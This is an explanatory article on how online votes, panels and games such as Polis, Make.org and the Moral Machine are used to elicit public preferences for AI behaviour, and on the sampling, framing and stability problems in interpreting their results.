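# Eliciting public preferences for AI behaviour through online voting

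## What these votes are and how their results reach an AI system

In online votes on AI behaviour, members of the public propose, judge and rank short ideas about how AI systems should act. AI developers, governments and civic groups have run such votes since 2023, often on software already used for questions like city planning or the regulation of ride-hailing. Each idea is called a *statement* and is typically one sentence long, such as "A chatbot should refuse to answer medical questions." The body that sets up the vote, called the *convener*, writes the question, invites people and decides which of their statements other participants will see. It usually also writes *seed statements* before voting opens, so that the earliest visitors have something to vote on.

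### Why there is anything to vote on

Developers have two main ways to shape the conduct of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human ratings. Paid workers compare several replies to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like those. In the second, the developer writes principles for how the model should behave, has a model use them to write examples and rank replies, and trains on the results. A document containing such principles is called a *constitution*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its current constitution both to write examples and to rank replies, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a comparable document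 called the Model Spec.

Written principles make a public vote practical because anyone can read a principle and object to it, whereas nobody can sensibly vote on a large set of individual ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes much the same point in comparing the two methods, noting that crowdworkers' choices are opaque while the public can understand and debate a list of principles.

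Somebody has to choose how an AI model should behave, because many requests have no single answer that everyone would accept as morally right, and intelligence alone does not tell a model which trade-off to make. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a sufficiently clever model may be able to work out good behaviour by itself where success has an objective test, as in mathematics. At present, the developer's employees make these choices. Lawfare, a law and security publication, says only a handful of employees are involved, while OpenAI says that dozens of staff contribute text to the Model Spec and that anyone at the company can propose changes.

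According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen external reviewers read Anthropic's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution in the legal sense, one that comes from the governed. Amanda Askell, its primary author, told W Magazine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hoped to consult as widely as possible, first with the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then with other countries. Even that would be consultation with chosen readers rather than a vote.

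Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) makes the case for asking the public by acknowledging that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. OpenAI gave a similar reason in *Collective alignment* (2025) and added that it wanted more legitimacy for the way it shapes its models. A company that wants legitimacy also has a motive to hold a vote for show, and *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) warns that poorly designed research with the public can end as "participation washing".

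The exercises go back to June 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project, in *AI Risk Prioritization*, had Americans rank their worries about AI, with OpenAI interested in the results. That October, Anthropic published its experiment with a publicly written constitution, and Meta held a forum on generative AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes that forum and the one that followed in October 2024. The French civic platform Make.org ran an open consultation on AI in the autumn of 2024, and OpenAI compared the preferences of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec in August 2025. In 2026 the companies mostly published documents of their own, Anthropic in January and Microsoft in September, although Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also mentions asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from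 AI.

Several people have to act on a vote's result before it changes a model. Suppose most participants agree that a chatbot should refuse to answer medical questions. The convener has to decide whether that counts as a result. Someone then has to turn it into a rule a model can apply, which means deciding whether "How much paracetamol is safe?" is a medical question. The developer has to accept the rule and train on it, and the training has to work, which isn't guaranteed. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training but says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

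### What a participant sees

All Our Ideas, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues at Princeton launched in 2010, shows participants a question and two possible answers. They click the one they think is better, or "I can't decide", and get another pair. Nieman Lab traced the design to a website where visitors picked the cuter of two kittens. Participants can judge as many or as few pairs as they like. They can also type in a new idea at any point, and if the convener approves it, it joins the pool from which later participants get their pairs. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, named this kind of instrument a *wiki survey* because respondents write part of it, as readers write Wikipedia. The results are on a separate screen so that participants don't see what others think while making a choice.

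In a *pairwise comparison*, a participant chooses between two ideas shown side by side. This forces people to set priorities, because they cannot rate every idea equally highly. However, a click records only which of the two ideas someone prefers, and a person who dislikes both will usually still pick one. The format is widely used. In *All Our Ideas*, the Citizens Foundation, which now maintains the software, counts about 31,000 wiki surveys and 69 million votes since 2010.

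Polis is an open-source program that dates from 2012. It shows participants one statement at a time, with a count of how many remain, and they choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters. If the convener has chosen strict moderation, a new statement is shown to other participants only after the convener approves it. Under permissive moderation, it is shown immediately and the convener can remove it later. The participant who wrote it is never told what the convener decided. The software groups participants who vote alike and shows everyone where the groups agree and disagree. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied the voting records of 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and that few participants returned for another session.

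Polis records whether a person accepts a statement at all, which All Our Ideas does not. However, it does not make people choose between statements. Someone can agree that a chatbot should protect privacy and also that it should report dangerous users to the police, without having to say which matters more when the two conflict.

Make.org is the best-known example of a third type, the proposal-and-vote site. Anyone can write a proposal in answer to an open question, and others vote that they support it, disagree or are neutral. They can also add labels such as "Favourite", "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". This resembles Polis, but after voting closes, Make.org's analysts group similar proposals into broader ideas. According to *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org's account of its method, each idea typically represents dozens or even hundreds of proposals. The percentage reported for an idea therefore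 summarises votes on many differently worded proposals, and the wording in the report may be one that no participant voted on. Make.org's AI consultation, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, drew 649 proposals and 121,325 votes from 11,661 participants in under seven weeks.

### Who is voting

The three platforms use different questions, but who answers them matters more for most of what follows. Participants can join in one of three ways. In an *open vote*, anyone who hears of it may take part. For a *recruited sample*, the convener or a survey firm invites or pays particular people, often until the group matches the census on traits such as age and sex. For a *random sample*, the convener draws names at random from a list of the whole population.

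In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 3,000 (30%) think the public library's new chatbot should refuse medical questions. To find out what residents think, the library tries all three methods with 400 people each.

- It puts a link on its website. A nurse who has seen patients act on bad advice shares the link with colleagues, and they share it further. Of the 400 people who vote, 240 agree with the statement, or 60%.
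- It pays a survey firm for 400 residents whose ages and sexes match the town's. They all belong to the firm's online panel, and people who fill in surveys on a screen for money happen to be more at ease with chatbots than their neighbours. Only 88 agree, or 22%.
- It draws 400 names by lot from the list of residents and persuades every one of them to answer. The result will vary from draw to draw, but it will usually land within four or five points of 30%.

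The open vote went wrong through *self-selection*, because people chose whether to take part and those who cared about the issue were more likely to do so. The panel is better in one respect, since it includes people who would never have clicked the library's link, but matching on age and sex does not correct for other differences. The random draw works this well only because everyone answered. If only 120 of the 400 reply, self-selection returns, and drawing names at random cannot by itself remove it.

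The ages of voters in Make.org's consultation give a real example of self-selection. People aged 25 to 44 make up 29% of the population that Make.org used for comparison, but they cast 18% of the votes. People aged 55 to 64 make up 16% of that population and cast 24% of the votes. Someone would have to check whether more young voters would have changed the result, because the age figures alone don't show this.

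The best-known exercises with AI developers used recruited samples. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 ranking used 1,000 Americans chosen to match the country's demographics, and Anthropic used a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries and had them rank model replies instead of voting on statements. Most online civic votes, by contrast, are open to anyone. New York City's government, for instance, publicized its 2010 All Our Ideas survey on sustainability at community meetings and on social media, and anyone who heard of it could take part.

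Open votes and votes by recruited samples can run on the same software. New York's open vote used All Our Ideas, and so did the 2023 vote by recruited Americans. Anthropic's recruited sample voted on Polis, as did the 33,547 people in the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, who were early supporters of a German left-wing movement and had been asked by its organisers what it should stand for. We can therefore infer very little about a recruited panel on Polis from who turns up for an open vote there, and a reassuring result from a recruited panel is not evidence that an open vote is sound.

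The word "representative" is also confusing. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, and the reviewers found that the papers used the term inconsistently. It may mean that the sample was drawn at random, that it matches the census on two or three traits, or that some respondents were counted more than others afterwards (*weighting*). Readers therefore need to check which meaning applies.

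### What the voters said, what everyone thinks, and what a developer should do

In the library's open vote, 60% of voters wanted the chatbot to refuse medical questions. A newspaper could conclude from this that most voters want the rule, that the town wants it, and that the library should adopt it. People move from one conclusion to the next without noticing, but each needs a different kind of support.

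The voting records show what the voters said, and in the invented case they are simple to read. Records from a real platform need more careful reading because participants see only some of the statements, the convener has removed others, and a pass can mean indifference or confusion.

In the invented town, the whole population would not give the same answer as the voters; the true figure is 30%. The library could not have learned this from the 400 votes alone. It would need information about the people who did not vote, from either a random sample or a comparison of voters with everyone else.

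*Should the result bind the developer?* This is a question about authority, and the answers to the other two questions don't settle it. The library might reasonably follow the 60% even though the town disagrees, if the nurses who voted know of harms their neighbours have never seen. It could also reasonably ignore a rule that 90% of the town supports, if the rule would cut off the few residents who have no doctor. An election is binding even when many people don't vote and nobody checks what they would have chosen, because its rules gave everyone a vote and set the effect of the result in advance.

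AI developers have not committed to following the results of these votes. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to be what the Collective Intelligence Project called a "committed audience", which meant that it would join a discussion with participants, consider the findings and respond to them. Two years later OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its own participants' answers suggested, deferred others and set the rest aside. Tahaei and colleagues apply Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation to AI surveys. On that ladder, OpenAI's approach is consultation, the fourth of eight rungs, because the company listens to people but still makes the decision itself.

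A binding version might look like the proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitioners. A developer could still train its models on something else, but it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of the three. Members would begin with a three-month briefing on AI. That is probably wise, but by the time they chose, they would know much more about AI than the public they were drawn from, and they might not choose what that public would.

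## Choosing what to ask the public

Before anyone votes, the convener has to decide what participants will judge, and this decision can change the result. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should give political opinions. A convener could put the issue to the public in at least four ways:

- As a general rule, with participants agreeing or disagreeing that "A chatbot should not give political opinions."
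- As a risk, with participants saying whether chatbots that sway elections worry them more than fraud or job losses.
- As example answers, with participants rating several replies to "Should abortion be legal?", some of which take a side.
- As a dilemma. A woman votes in an hour, has told the chatbot what she cares about and asks it to name a candidate. Participants say what it should do.

The same person could easily agree with the rule and then want the chatbot to help the woman.

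### Rules and risks

General rules are the closest of the four to what a developer writes in a constitution. In the 2023 PRISM survey, 1,500 paid online workers in 75 countries were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter. 18% of respondents did not want the AI to influence users' political opinions, while 1% wanted it to. Some of the 18% wanted to make up their own minds, and others expected the AI to be biased.

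Because nobody had suggested these values to the respondents, their answers show what they care about enough to bring up. But the answers averaged only 40 words, and the typical respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so people who didn't mention political influence may not have thought of it.

A general rule also doesn't show which cases people had in mind. A rule about influence, for example, leaves open whether a chatbot influences someone by listing the arguments on both sides, or by giving its opinion when the user asks for it. Many PRISM respondents wrote exceptions into their rules, such as "unless otherwise asked", which an agree button can't record. A developer that copies a popular rule like this into its constitution will still need an employee to decide what counts as influence.

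Asking people about risks shows what they want dealt with first. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) collected the fears and hopes of 330 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They compared these with interviews of 100 prominent people in AI. The public stood out for fearing that AI would get out of control, while the prominent people talked more about regulation.

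A developer can use such a ranking to decide what to research or test. If participants put election manipulation at the top, the developer could measure how far its chatbot shifts users' political views. It still wouldn't know whether the chatbot should refuse political questions, present both sides, or give an opinion and label it as one. People who share a concern may want opposite remedies. Among the PRISM respondents who complained of bias, some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one.

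### Example answers

Example answers give people something concrete to react to. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. They took questions from Reddit and had five AI models answer them as they normally would. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write three more answers to each question, two arguing for opposite sides and a third giving a short paragraph to both. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

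Participants rated answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, they gave about 0.75 to answers that argued their own side and less than 0.5 to answers that argued the other side. Balanced answers scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

A developer could use these ratings to build either of two quite different chatbots. If it wants answers that both sides can accept, it should train the model to present both sides. Training the model to please each user as much as possible will instead produce a chatbot that tells people what they already think, because those answers scored highest. The participants only rated answers, and nobody asked them which chatbot they wanted.

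*AI's Political Architecture* describes an earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall that reached a more optimistic conclusion. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. However, the same evaluators rated both slant and quality, and people who like an answer may be less likely to call it slanted. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by commissioning one-sided answers and assigning them at random, so their finding that people slightly prefer answers that favour their own side is more convincing.

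People may rate an answer poorly for its politics, its length or its tone, so it helps to ask them why. One of Stray and colleagues' participants disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) showed 114 Americans GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants explained to a chatbot what they thought of it and discussed it in groups before voting on how future models should interpret such videos. The participants prioritised clear facts, objectivity and emotional neutrality, whereas the ten journalists interviewed for the study put more weight on emotion and narrative.

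A developer can train directly on ratings of example answers without anyone writing a rule. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also had people rank replies. The drawback is coverage, since a developer may not be able to infer from ratings of answers about abortion what people want from answers about a war or a local mayor.

### Dilemmas and the Moral Machine

A dilemma makes people choose between two things they value. The best-known example, about self-driving cars, comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers launched in June 2016. Anyone could play, so it was an open vote. By December 2017 it had recorded 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018).

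Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. If the car stayed on course it would kill one group of characters, and if it swerved it would kill another. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred, 13 times per session. The game varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
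- whether pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else that varied. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, which means that players choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four.

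The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. The preference for the young clashed with a 2017 rule from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which barred cars from distinguishing between people by age.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The more a country resembled the United States culturally, the more its players' choices resembled those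 of Americans (a correlation of 0.49).

Most players who filled in an optional survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. To see whether this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, on sex, age, income and education. All the preferences kept their direction and order except the one between passengers and pedestrians, which was the second weakest of the nine. An excess of young men therefore probably did not produce the main American results. But the check covers only one country and four traits, and it doesn't show whether people who play a game about fatal car crashes differ from people of the same age and income who don't. The researchers warned policymakers against treating the data as decisive.

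Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine gave players who thought a car should ignore sex no way to say so. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, from samples resembling the two populations, how self-driving cars should behave. One group had to choose whom to save, as in the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

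These figures are compatible because someone who thinks sex should make no difference still has to choose an option, and even a slight leaning is enough to decide their choice. If most people lean slightly the same way, the total looks like a strong conviction. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored personal features and considered only factors such as the number of lives at stake.

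In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option did not. The same policy could have been described as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already partly addressed this in a study of 843 Americans, which reworded the option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On the question about sex, 92.6% still chose equal treatment. But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the gentler wording, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare law-abiding pedestrians over lawbreakers.

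The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after the game, used sliders to say how much each factor should matter. Players could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups equally, and this was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status. For age, players still favoured the young. One weakness is that each slider started at a position estimated from the player's choices in the game, which may have led some players to leave sliders there, although more than 99% moved at least one.

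In both teams' data, most people want a car to ignore sex, fitness and status, if given that option. The results differ on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. This difference may come from the wording or from comparing recruited participants with self-selected players, and neither study can separate the two explanations. Paulo and Bigman later added that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and proposed asking about impartiality instead.

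A convener who asks about political opinions can make the same mistake. If participants must choose whether a chatbot recommends the left-wing or the right-wing candidate, many will pick their own and nobody can say "neither". In the case of the woman who votes in an hour, participants should also be able to choose refusing to recommend anyone, or comparing both candidates' plans with what she has said she wants. The developer would then learn whether people put helpfulness or neutrality first when the two conflict, which it can't learn from a list of approved rules. But the answers would cover only this case, and participants might answer differently if she had a week to decide.

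### When popular rules conflict

In PRISM, 729 people asked for truthfulness and nobody asked for less of it. The statement "AI should be truthful" would probably win nearly everyone's agreement on Polis too. But when PRISM respondents explained what they meant, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of the argument, and some wanted facts that people don't like to hear. A chatbot asked whether immigration lowers wages might give a different answer under each reading, even though all of these respondents would have voted for the same rule. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had trouble classifying such answers. When two people independently coded a sample for the values expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

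A convener can often spot an empty rule before the vote by asking whether anyone would defend the opposite. Nobody wants a lying chatbot, so support for truthfulness doesn't help a developer choose between the answers it is considering. The 49% in PRISM who asked for truthfulness are more informative than 99% agreement with a ready-made statement would be, because they used one of their few sentences on it when they could have asked for something else.

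More precise rules create a different problem because they can conflict, even when each is popular. In a vote of 100 people, "A chatbot should answer users' questions directly" and "A chatbot should not influence how people vote" might each win 85% support. A user might then ask, "Which candidate's tax plan would leave me with more money?" A direct answer may well influence the user's vote.

At least 70 of the 100 people must support both rules, since only 15 reject each one. Suppose exactly 70 do. The vote doesn't record which rule they would give up in this case, so the table shows two possibilities.

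| Which rules people support | Number of people | Want a direct answer, possibility A | Want a direct answer, possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "answer directly" | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both rules | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Only "do not influence" | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The votes on the two rules are the same whether 65% want the chatbot to answer (possibility A) or 65% want it to hold back (possibility B). They are compatible with anything from 15% to 85% wanting a direct answer, so the convener has to ask about the case to find out how many do.

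### Testing whether a vote has tapped a value

Some answers may not reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many areas people have no preference until someone asks them for one. The result of a vote in such an area would depend as much on the question as on the voters. Conveners can check for this by asking some participants a few extra questions.

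A convener could test whether a result depends on wording by showing half the participants "A chatbot should not give political opinions" and the other half "A chatbot should keep its political views to itself." A large difference in support would suggest that the wording strongly affects the result. Stray and colleagues had participants rate each answer on several statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The ratings correlated strongly, but the exact numbers varied between statements. Balanced answers scored up to 10% lower on approval than answers on the participant's own side, but no more than 2% lower on fairness.

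A change in wording can also change the facts that people are judging. In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public imagined working at a company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, then answered a support-or-oppose question on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.04 when the scenario did not mention safeguards, −0.70 when it said there were none and +0.25 when it said there were some. Safeguards are a good reason to answer differently, and conveners can allow for this by writing the condition into the statement. Trying out statements on a few participants beforehand would help to catch missing conditions, but in 38 of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, participants gave no feedback at the design stage.

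*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with some pairs repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the layout to make repeats harder to recognise. Individuals almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but they did so about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. The samples were small (19 and 52 people), but *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a similar pattern among 404 people, whose answers were less stable when a choice between patients involved more trade-offs.

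Random changes in people's answers shrink a majority but don't overturn it. Suppose 70% of people prefer option A, and each person has a 14% chance of clicking the wrong option. The expected vote for A is 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14, or about 64%. Changes that mostly go one way, for example after a scandal involving a chatbot, could overturn the majority.

Preferences about AI answers may be less stable than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time (17 out of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, but a convener could reasonably give less weight to slight preferences.

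General instructions may last longer. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of the original PRISM participants what they had written in 2023 and invited them to edit it. They changed an average of 57 characters, roughly ten words. This is an easier test of stability because participants could see their old answers and may have left them alone to stay consistent or to avoid the effort of editing.

*Will people accept a trade-off?* People can agree that a chatbot should be politically neutral without giving anything up. Stray and colleagues roughly estimated how much approval neutrality loses by comparing balanced answers with answers that took the participant's side. The average loss was under 10%, but it reached 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. This measure is indirect, because each participant saw only one answer per issue and never had to give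 up one they preferred. *Discrete choice* experiments make people give something up by having them choose between options that are each better in some respects. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this design with 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany, who made 11 choices between AI systems with different traits.

Predicting choices in new cases is the hardest test of a vote and the closest to what a developer needs, since a model will constantly meet situations that nobody voted on. Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each person's choices in a single session, then used it to predict that person's choices for millions of possible pairs of patients. In the larger of their studies, two models trained on different sessions by the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%, so knowing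 whose answers they were helped surprisingly little. Even models of an artificial chooser that followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement came from the models themselves.

A convener could run a simpler version with the political-opinions rule. After the vote, participants would rate a few chatbot answers, some of them one-sided, on issues the vote did not mention. If supporters of the rule like the one-sided answers as much as its opponents do, a developer shouldn't expect the rule to produce answers its supporters prefer.

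## Who turns up and how much they vote

The convener can recruit voters by publishing an open call, inviting particular groups, paying a survey panel or inviting people at random. The choice affects how many people vote and how well the convener can tell who is missing.

### Ways to find voters

An open call costs little, because the convener only has to publicise a link, but turnout is hard to predict. In late 2020, São Paulo let residents propose and vote on city spending entirely online. Participation rose from about 2,100 people at the previous year's meetings to more than 12,300, according to *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025). That was still only about one in a thousand of the city's more than 11 million residents. The paper adds that the online format probably attracted younger and more varied people, but this is an inference from how such platforms usually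 work. The convener of an open call also can't calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

Targeted invitations take more staff time. The convener contacts organisations whose members it wants to hear from, which can bring in people who would never have seen a public link. But the convener decides whose views are needed, and the people it invites may have more in common than it intended. For example, members of a think tank's youth network are probably unusually interested in policy for their age.

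With a paid panel, the convener buys a set number of answers and can specify the mix of ages and sexes. Each participant adds to the cost, but payment brings in people with no particular interest in AI.

Random invitation usually costs the most per person, because many people decline and the convener must invite others. It therefore suits small groups that meet for longer. In November 2025, the Swiss technical university EPFL brought together 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who wrote 20 proposals on AI. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of the region (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). Forty people are enough for a discussion but too few to estimate public opinion precisely. Even if everyone invited had accepted, a 50% result would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

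### Make.org's open call

Make.org ran its consultation for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies that France hosted in February 2025. Its partners were the university Sciences Po, the French government's digital advisory council and two research groups. Anyone could take part in English or French, while academics and organisations could send written contributions through a separate platform, according to the launch announcement, *AI and Democracy* (2024).

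Voting in the consultation *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* ran from 18 September to 4 November 2024. Make.org set a target of 100,000 votes and asked participants to share the consultation with their friends. With 24 days to go, the consultation had 21,278 votes. More than 80% of the final 121,325 came in after that.

The 11,661 participants cast about ten votes each. The results page lists 649 proposals, while Make.org's full results report gives 575, of which 502 passed moderation. If 502 proposals were open to voting, the average participant voted on about 2% of them, and each proposal received about 240 votes. If the site also chose at random which participants saw which proposals, a proposal that half of all participants would support could easily score anywhere from 44% to 56%.

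To allow for some of this uncertainty, Make.org filtered out borderline proposals. It kept those with over 63% in favour as popular, and those with under 55% in favour and over 20% against as controversial. After grouping, 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones remained. The most popular idea, with 86% support, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society.

Participants wrote more proposals about using AI to simplify administrative procedures than about any other idea, 56 in all, but the idea was controversial. One of these proposals split voters evenly, with 43% on each side. Someone who counted proposals instead of votes would have mistaken the idea for the public's top priority. Voters were also not all enthusiastic about AI, as 49% agreed with a proposal to stop using it and 39% disagreed.

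Make.org's results page breaks the votes down by age and gender. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the comparison population. Men cast 50%, women 46% and non-binary people 4%. Because these are shares of votes, a few older people who voted hundreds of times could account for part of the age gap. The breakdown leaves out education and experience with AI, which may well matter more than age for opinions about AI.

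The organisers promised participants that they would present the proposals and votes to the summit's working groups. Three days before the summit, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) co-hosted a morning of talks on public participation in AI (CESE, *IA : la voie citoyenne*, 2025). The programme includes a presentation of the results by Sciences Po. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, later drew on the consultation for a survey about priorities in AI governance. The results therefore reached people who could use them, but none of this shows that the votes influenced a decision at the summit.

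### Recursive Public

A year earlier, OpenAI had funded ten teams to test ways of getting public input on AI. One team combined Chatham House, a British think tank, with the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, and vTaiwan, a volunteer group known for running Polis consultations on Taiwanese laws. Their project, described in *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), aimed to let several groups choose which questions about AI needed answering and then vote on some of them in more detail.

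The team had no recruitment budget, so it used a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders programme and Effective Altruism London, and relied on people to pass the invitation on. It recruited 528 people this way for an international group. Another 327 came from Chatham House's youth network, and 212 joined in Taiwan. More than 700 people took part in the online votes, so about a third of the 1,067 recruits apparently never voted.

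Members of the international group came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the United Kingdom. About 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. The last share is far higher than in any country's population, so the recruitment channels must have strongly affected who joined.

Devine and colleagues defend this kind of recruitment. vTaiwan tries to involve everyone with a stake in a decision, and when it considered Uber, it made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part. Such a process can succeed even if its participants don't match the census, provided that no important group is missing. It is easier to judge whether a group is missing for taxi regulation than for chatbots, which affect almost everyone.

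The team also concluded that a significant proportion of the general public wants to take part in governing AI, but its evidence doesn't support this. It recruited a thousand people through policy newsletters and professional contacts, which shows only that people in those networks are interested. It also has no count of those who saw the invitation and didn't respond.

Each statement also got few votes. The international group voted on 389 statements, and one of the most popular, which called for education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI, got 77 votes for and 3 against. That is impressive agreement, but from only about 15% of the 528 members.

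### How much people vote on Polis

The 119 Polis conversations in Gelauff's collection give a better idea of what a convener can expect. The median conversation had 332 participants, half of them had between 176 and 552, and the largest had more than 33,000. Voting typically lasted 11 days.

Even these figures overstate typical turnout. Gelauff searched for conversations that someone had mentioned publicly, and excluded 94 of them because fewer than 100 people had voted. Including them would bring the median below 176. The collection also mixes open votes with votes by invited groups, and 22 of the conversations come from one Slovak organisation.

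The median conversation had 32.5 votes per participant, about three times Make.org's average, but the number varied widely between people. In their first session, at least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote, and a quarter cast six or fewer. Polis generally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, so many of these low-voting participants count towards turnout but not towards the groups. A tenth of participants cast 136 votes or more.

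Nearly 30% of the participants counted in these percentages were early supporters of the new German left-wing movement, so they may have been keener to vote than most people.

In a typical first session, a participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes, or one every eight or nine seconds. That is enough time to read a statement and react to it, but not to think through many exceptions. In the median conversation, 89.1% of participants came only once. The true figure may be lower, because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and counts someone who returns on another device as a new participant.

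Only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. The others could choose only among ideas supplied by the convener and this minority.

Offering more statements does little to increase voting. Across the conversations, a 10% increase in the number of statements was associated with about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would raise votes per person by about 14%. If 300 people cast 30 votes each on 100 statements, each statement gets an average of 90 votes. With 200 statements, they would cast about 34 votes each, and each statement would average only about 51.

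Shorter lists may even get people to vote more. Conversations where participants tended to vote on nearly everything available to them had a median of 85 statements, and the median participant cast 33 votes in the first session. Where people tended to leave long before the end, the medians were 208 statements and 27 votes. Participants spent 226 seconds in both cases. Gelauff suggests that people who can see the end of a list try to reach it. However, this was not an experiment, and grouping conversations by how much of the list people finished would probably produce some difference in votes even if list length had no effect.

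### When a few people cast most of the votes

A small share of participants usually accounts for much of the activity online. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a study of French Facebook comments, cites Gibson's 2019 figures, in which the most active 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of the comments and the most active 10% wrote 66.8%. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that inequality in news comments came mainly from very active people posting far more than others, and much less from infrequent commenters posting little.

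Voting on Polis is probably more equal than this, because the number of statements limits how many votes each person can cast. Gelauff's figures imply that the most active tenth of voters cast at least 23% of the votes, though the true share could be much higher. All Our Ideas has no such limit in practice, since the software can keep producing new pairs.

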